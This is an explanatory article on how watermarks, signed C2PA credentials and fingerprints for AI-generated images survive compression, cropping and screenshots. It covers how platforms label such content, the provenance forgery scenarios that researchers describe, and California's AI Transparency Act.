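EU law requires pharmacists to scan a medicine pack before handing it over. Nobody has a similar duty to check a photograph, but most pictures that spread widely pass through a platform such as Instagram or YouTube. The platform's software could read a picture's marks once and show the result to everyone. This would work only if the marks arrived intact and the platform looked for them and displayed what it found.

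### From the generator to a screenshot

Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a picture of the flooded station. The tool adds a hidden watermark to the pixels and attaches a signed record that identifies the picture as AI-made.

The signed record can disappear before anyone posts the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the record when users pressed the download button but lost it when they right-clicked and chose "Save as".

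The platform usually compresses the picture at upload and may also delete the record. Even if the record stays attached, its hash no longer matches the compressed file. The watermark is more likely to survive. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available watermarks on 85 images and could still detect Meta's PixelSeal in every one after ordinary JPEG compression.

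Next, someone crops the picture and reposts it. Keeping the middle half of its width and height leaves a quarter of the picture. After that crop, PixelSeal still had 83% of its bits right on average, well above the 65% needed for detection. TrustMark, another open watermark, fell to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Finally, someone takes a screenshot, which creates a new file with no signed record. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* by shrinking, compressing and re-enlarging 500 images, and still detected the PixelSeal watermark in all of them.

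So the watermark is probably the only mark left by the time the picture reaches a group chat. These tests didn't cover the watermarks that Google and OpenAI use. They also involved only ordinary handling, and deliberate attempts to remove a watermark are much more effective.

### What platforms do with the marks

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight platforms removed the signed record from one Sora video. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

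In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026, tested platforms with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* compares the results with the kinds of metadata each platform seemed to read. Google and OpenAI put the AI disclosure in a signed C2PA record, while Meta used an unsigned IPTC metadata tag.

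| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the IPTC tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC tag, but not C2PA records |

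Many of the failures were therefore format problems, which are easier to fix than forged signatures. IPTC recommends that AI companies add both kinds of metadata. Platforms could also read more formats, and some are starting to. According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026), Instagram will start labelling camera pictures that have Content Credentials, including those from Pixel phones.

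The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that platforms that can detect AI videos don't always label them right away, and a label added the next day doesn't help people who have already watched.

A browser could check an image for a watermark without the platform's cooperation, as long as the watermark survived the upload. In May 2026 Google announced that Chrome and Search would be able to look for its watermark in images, according to The Verge (2026).

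### What labels do to belief

People seem to pay attention to labels when they see them. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that AI labels effectively informed people that content was fake. PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* reports a large drop in clicks. Clicks don't measure belief, but the result suggests that advertisers have a reason to avoid labels.

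The effect on unlabelled pictures is harder to predict. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made. If the platform labels 67% of them, about 8% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made. If it labels 14%, as Instagram did, the figure is about 18%, barely lower than the 20% for the whole feed, so a missing label on Instagram should hardly change anyone's opinion of a picture.

People may read too much into a missing label. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people rate headlines without warnings as more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. Their warnings were about whether a headline was true, not whether AI had made it, so AI labels may have a different effect.

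Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes research suggesting that deepfakes are likely to spread distrust of all news on social media. That research tested fake videos, not labels. Patchy labels in a feed could lead some viewers to trust unlabelled pictures too much and others to doubt genuine ones, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

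YouTube now labels some AI content automatically, and these labels can be wrong. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* warns brands that they may have to dispute labels on videos with little or no AI content.

### Finding a lost credential

If a platform deletes a picture's signed record, whoever signed the picture may still have a copy in a database. A checking tool can find that copy by reading an identifier in the picture's watermark or by looking up its fingerprint.

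Recovering an identifier from a watermark requires the mark to be more intact than simply detecting it does. At the setting that Kazempourradi and colleagues rated best overall, PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits after JPEG compression, but all 256 bits were right in only 32% of the images, and a single wrong bit gives the wrong identifier. TrustMark includes extra bits for correcting errors, and its standard version recovered the identifier from every compressed image. Averaged over all 14 kinds of edit in the test, it succeeded about 85% of the time.

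Because error correction fixes small mistakes, it can sometimes turn random noise into a valid code. TrustMark's decoder found an apparently valid code in at least one version of 6% to 15% of unmarked images, depending on the variant.

The tool will mislabel many genuine photographs if it reports a watermark as soon as it detects one, but very few if it looks up the identifier first, because it will almost never find a record. TrustMark's identifiers have 61 bits, or about 2.3 billion billion possible values. Even with 100 million registered pictures, a random identifier would have less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching one.

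Fingerprints work on pictures that nobody watermarked, but they produce more false matches as the register grows. Kazempourradi and colleagues used a register of 98,985 images and set each method to wrongly match at most one pair of images in 10 million. At that rate, a search for an unregistered picture would return about 0.01 false matches on average. With 10 million registered images, it would return about one, and the matched record could credit the picture to the wrong photographer.

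The best fingerprint method found 75.5% of the altered copies at that setting. The best one licensed for commercial use found 65%, and PDQ, an older method from Meta, found 49.5%. The methods did much worse on copies pasted into an imitation screenshot, with other material around the picture. The best method ranked the right original first for only 18% of these, and the best commercially usable one for 4%. So a person who captures the whole phone screen can defeat a fingerprint without meaning to.

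Using a watermark and a fingerprint together helps, because they tend to fail on different edits. At least one of them succeeded for 69% of the altered image copies. But adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of the images no longer matched their unmarked originals. A company that uses both should probably register the fingerprint of the version it releases.

### Microsoft's high-confidence results

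A checking tool that uses all three methods has to decide what to do when they disagree. Young and colleagues at Microsoft listed the possible results for a picture that an AI company makes and signs on its own servers. The attached credential can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint each have five possible results, including one in which the mark is readable but the stored record has disappeared.

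They found 60 combinations that could arise through errors or attacks, and only 20 give what they call high confidence. In those 20, either the picture has a valid credential that matches the file, or its watermark leads to a stored credential that does. High confidence means that the file is the one that was signed and that nobody has changed its record. The record could still be wrong if the signer was careless or deceived.

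Both routes require an exact match. A watermark can therefore fully restore a deleted record only if the platform didn't change the rest of the file. If the platform also compressed the picture, the tool may find the right credential but can't confirm that compression was the only change.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, to avoid misleading people. Under that rule, most viewers of the reposted station picture would see no result. The rule seems too cautious for AI watermarks, which can be good evidence that AI was involved even when nobody can confirm the details. A tool could report the watermark and add that the picture has changed since the generator made it.

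Young and colleagues' caution makes more sense given what they call reversal attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. In one example, someone uses an AI tool to alter an insignificant patch of a genuine photograph so that a short AI label leads viewers to dismiss the whole picture. They suggest showing the original and highlighting the edited area so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

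In the opposite attack, a forger removes the marks from an AI picture, takes a screenshot, and signs the screenshot as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. A tool can reject the picture once someone reports the theft and the trust list is updated, but until then it may show a high-confidence result.

A third attack uses a detector that works correctly. The forger gives a real photograph to an AI generator to make a similar synthetic picture, then runs that picture through the detector. The detector flags it as synthetic, and the forger presents the result as evidence that the real photograph is fake. Young and colleagues describe these attacks as scenarios and did not measure how many viewers they would fool.

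### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Someone can give an AI picture a misleading credential without stealing a certificate. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images, added a PixelSeal watermark to each and signed two versions of each one. The first version's credential identified the image as AI-made. The second's recorded only that someone had edited the file in a photo editor, and it left out the field for AI origin, which the C2PA standard makes optional.

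They then uploaded one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool. The tool displayed the image as AI-generated with the first credential and as human-edited with the second. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate. A forger with an ordinary editing program and a recognised certificate would avoid even that warning. The tool doesn't check for watermarks.

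As a remedy, Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both marks and raising an alarm if a file has an AI watermark but its credential doesn't mention AI. In their test, this check correctly classified all 3,500 images, including compressed, cropped and simulated-screenshot versions. They also suggest that editing programs look for a watermark before signing a file.

The tool got its perfect score under fairly easy conditions, because it was checking for a known watermark that nobody had tried to remove. If a forger removes the watermark first, only the misleading credential is left, and the joint check finds nothing wrong. In practice, the tool would also need access to many companies' watermark readers.

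A disagreement between marks doesn't show which one is misleading. Nemecek and colleagues call a picture with an AI watermark and a credential that omits AI an "authenticated fake". But a forger could copy an AI watermark onto a genuine press photograph and sign the altered file with an ordinary editing program. The original credential would no longer match the file, but the new one would. Since the new credential wouldn't mention AI, the joint check would classify the photograph as a fake. The marks can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when a designer edits an AI picture in a program that doesn't record where it came from. A picture editor can investigate these possibilities, but an automatic label should probably just report that the two marks disagree.

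### California's AI Transparency Act

California has decided not to leave labelling to the companies. The law's duties begin in stages.

| Who | From | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers with at least 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer users a visible label; provide a free public detection tool |
| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Look for standard provenance data, tell users clearly about it and let them inspect it |
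| Websites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a generator that fails to add the required marks |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028, for new devices | Add a hidden provenance record by default and give users a choice about it |

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first stage took effect in August. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, each violation carries a $5,000 penalty for every day it continues. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a large platform. Only public officials can enforce the law, so someone harmed by an unlabelled fake can't sue under it.

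Compliance has started slowly. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on its review, with WITNESS, of 13 AI companies that appeared to meet the law's size threshold. Seven seemed to have no public detection tool of their own. Among the other six, only one company's tool identified all the test images from its own generator.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current mark achieves this, since beginners can remove visible labels and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. How much the rule requires will depend on how officials and courts interpret the feasibility exception.

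The duty on platforms could make a real difference, because the audits found many marks that platforms could have read but didn't. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* requires platforms to look for any provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard. Young and colleagues point out that this may include ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform could then comply by showing a false date that a forger had typed in. It would be safer to show signed data separately, or to warn users that the rest is unsigned.

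A screenshot of the station picture doesn't keep the signed record, so when a user uploads one, the platform has no record to display. The law's rule on standard provenance data probably doesn't require the platform to search for every AI company's private watermark.

Legislators were still proposing changes in 2026. The California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), as amended in April, would stop platforms from knowingly removing provenance data from files that users download. It would also let platforms offer the data as a separate download. Another bill, SB 1000, which was pending when the first duties took effect, would remove the size threshold for AI providers.

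### Who pays for an unchecked fake

Most people who handle a fake picture have a less direct reason to check it than a shopkeeper has to check a banknote.

| Who accepts the fake | What it costs them | When they find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | The value of the note | Usually when the bank rejects it |
| Viewer | Usually nothing | Perhaps never |
| Platform | Little, unless a law imposes a fine | After complaints or press reports |
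| Newsroom | A correction and some lost trust | Often soon, from readers or rivals |
| Insurer | The payment on the claim | Perhaps never |
| Court | Nothing directly, but one side may lose the case | If the other side challenges the evidence |

The person depicted in a fake can be worse off than a shopkeeper handed a counterfeit note, because the shopkeeper has a chance to examine the note. Someone shown taking a bribe in a fake video may not learn about it until thousands of people have shared it.

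California's fines give platforms a reason to show marks, but not to look for unmarked fakes. In advertising, someone who doesn't control the label can bear the loss. PPC Land describes industry guidance that holds an advertiser responsible even if it supplied the right metadata and the platform failed to display the label. The advertiser can complain or advertise elsewhere, but it can't fix the platform's software.

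The insurer is most like the shopkeeper, but has much more to lose on each check. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs of dented cars, 10 of them fake, and pays $2,000 per claim. A detector that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine pictures would flag about 18 pictures, 8 of them fake. If a reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends half an hour on each, the reviews cost $270 and save $16,000. Google already suggests using its detection service to catch insurance fraud.

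An insurer can also search for reused photographs. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, fingerprints wrongly matched two different photographs of the same product at most 0.7% of the time. This suggests fingerprints could also tell one dented car from another, though product photographs are usually tidier than roadside pictures.

Courts work differently because the judge doesn't bear the loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) notes that recordings can be powerful evidence and that AI has made them much cheaper to fake. The party harmed by a false recording has a strong reason to challenge it and may know what really happened. But while a large company can pay an expert to examine a recording, a tenant disputing a deposit may not be able to afford one. The tenant may also be unable to pay to defend a genuine recording that the landlord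 calls fake.
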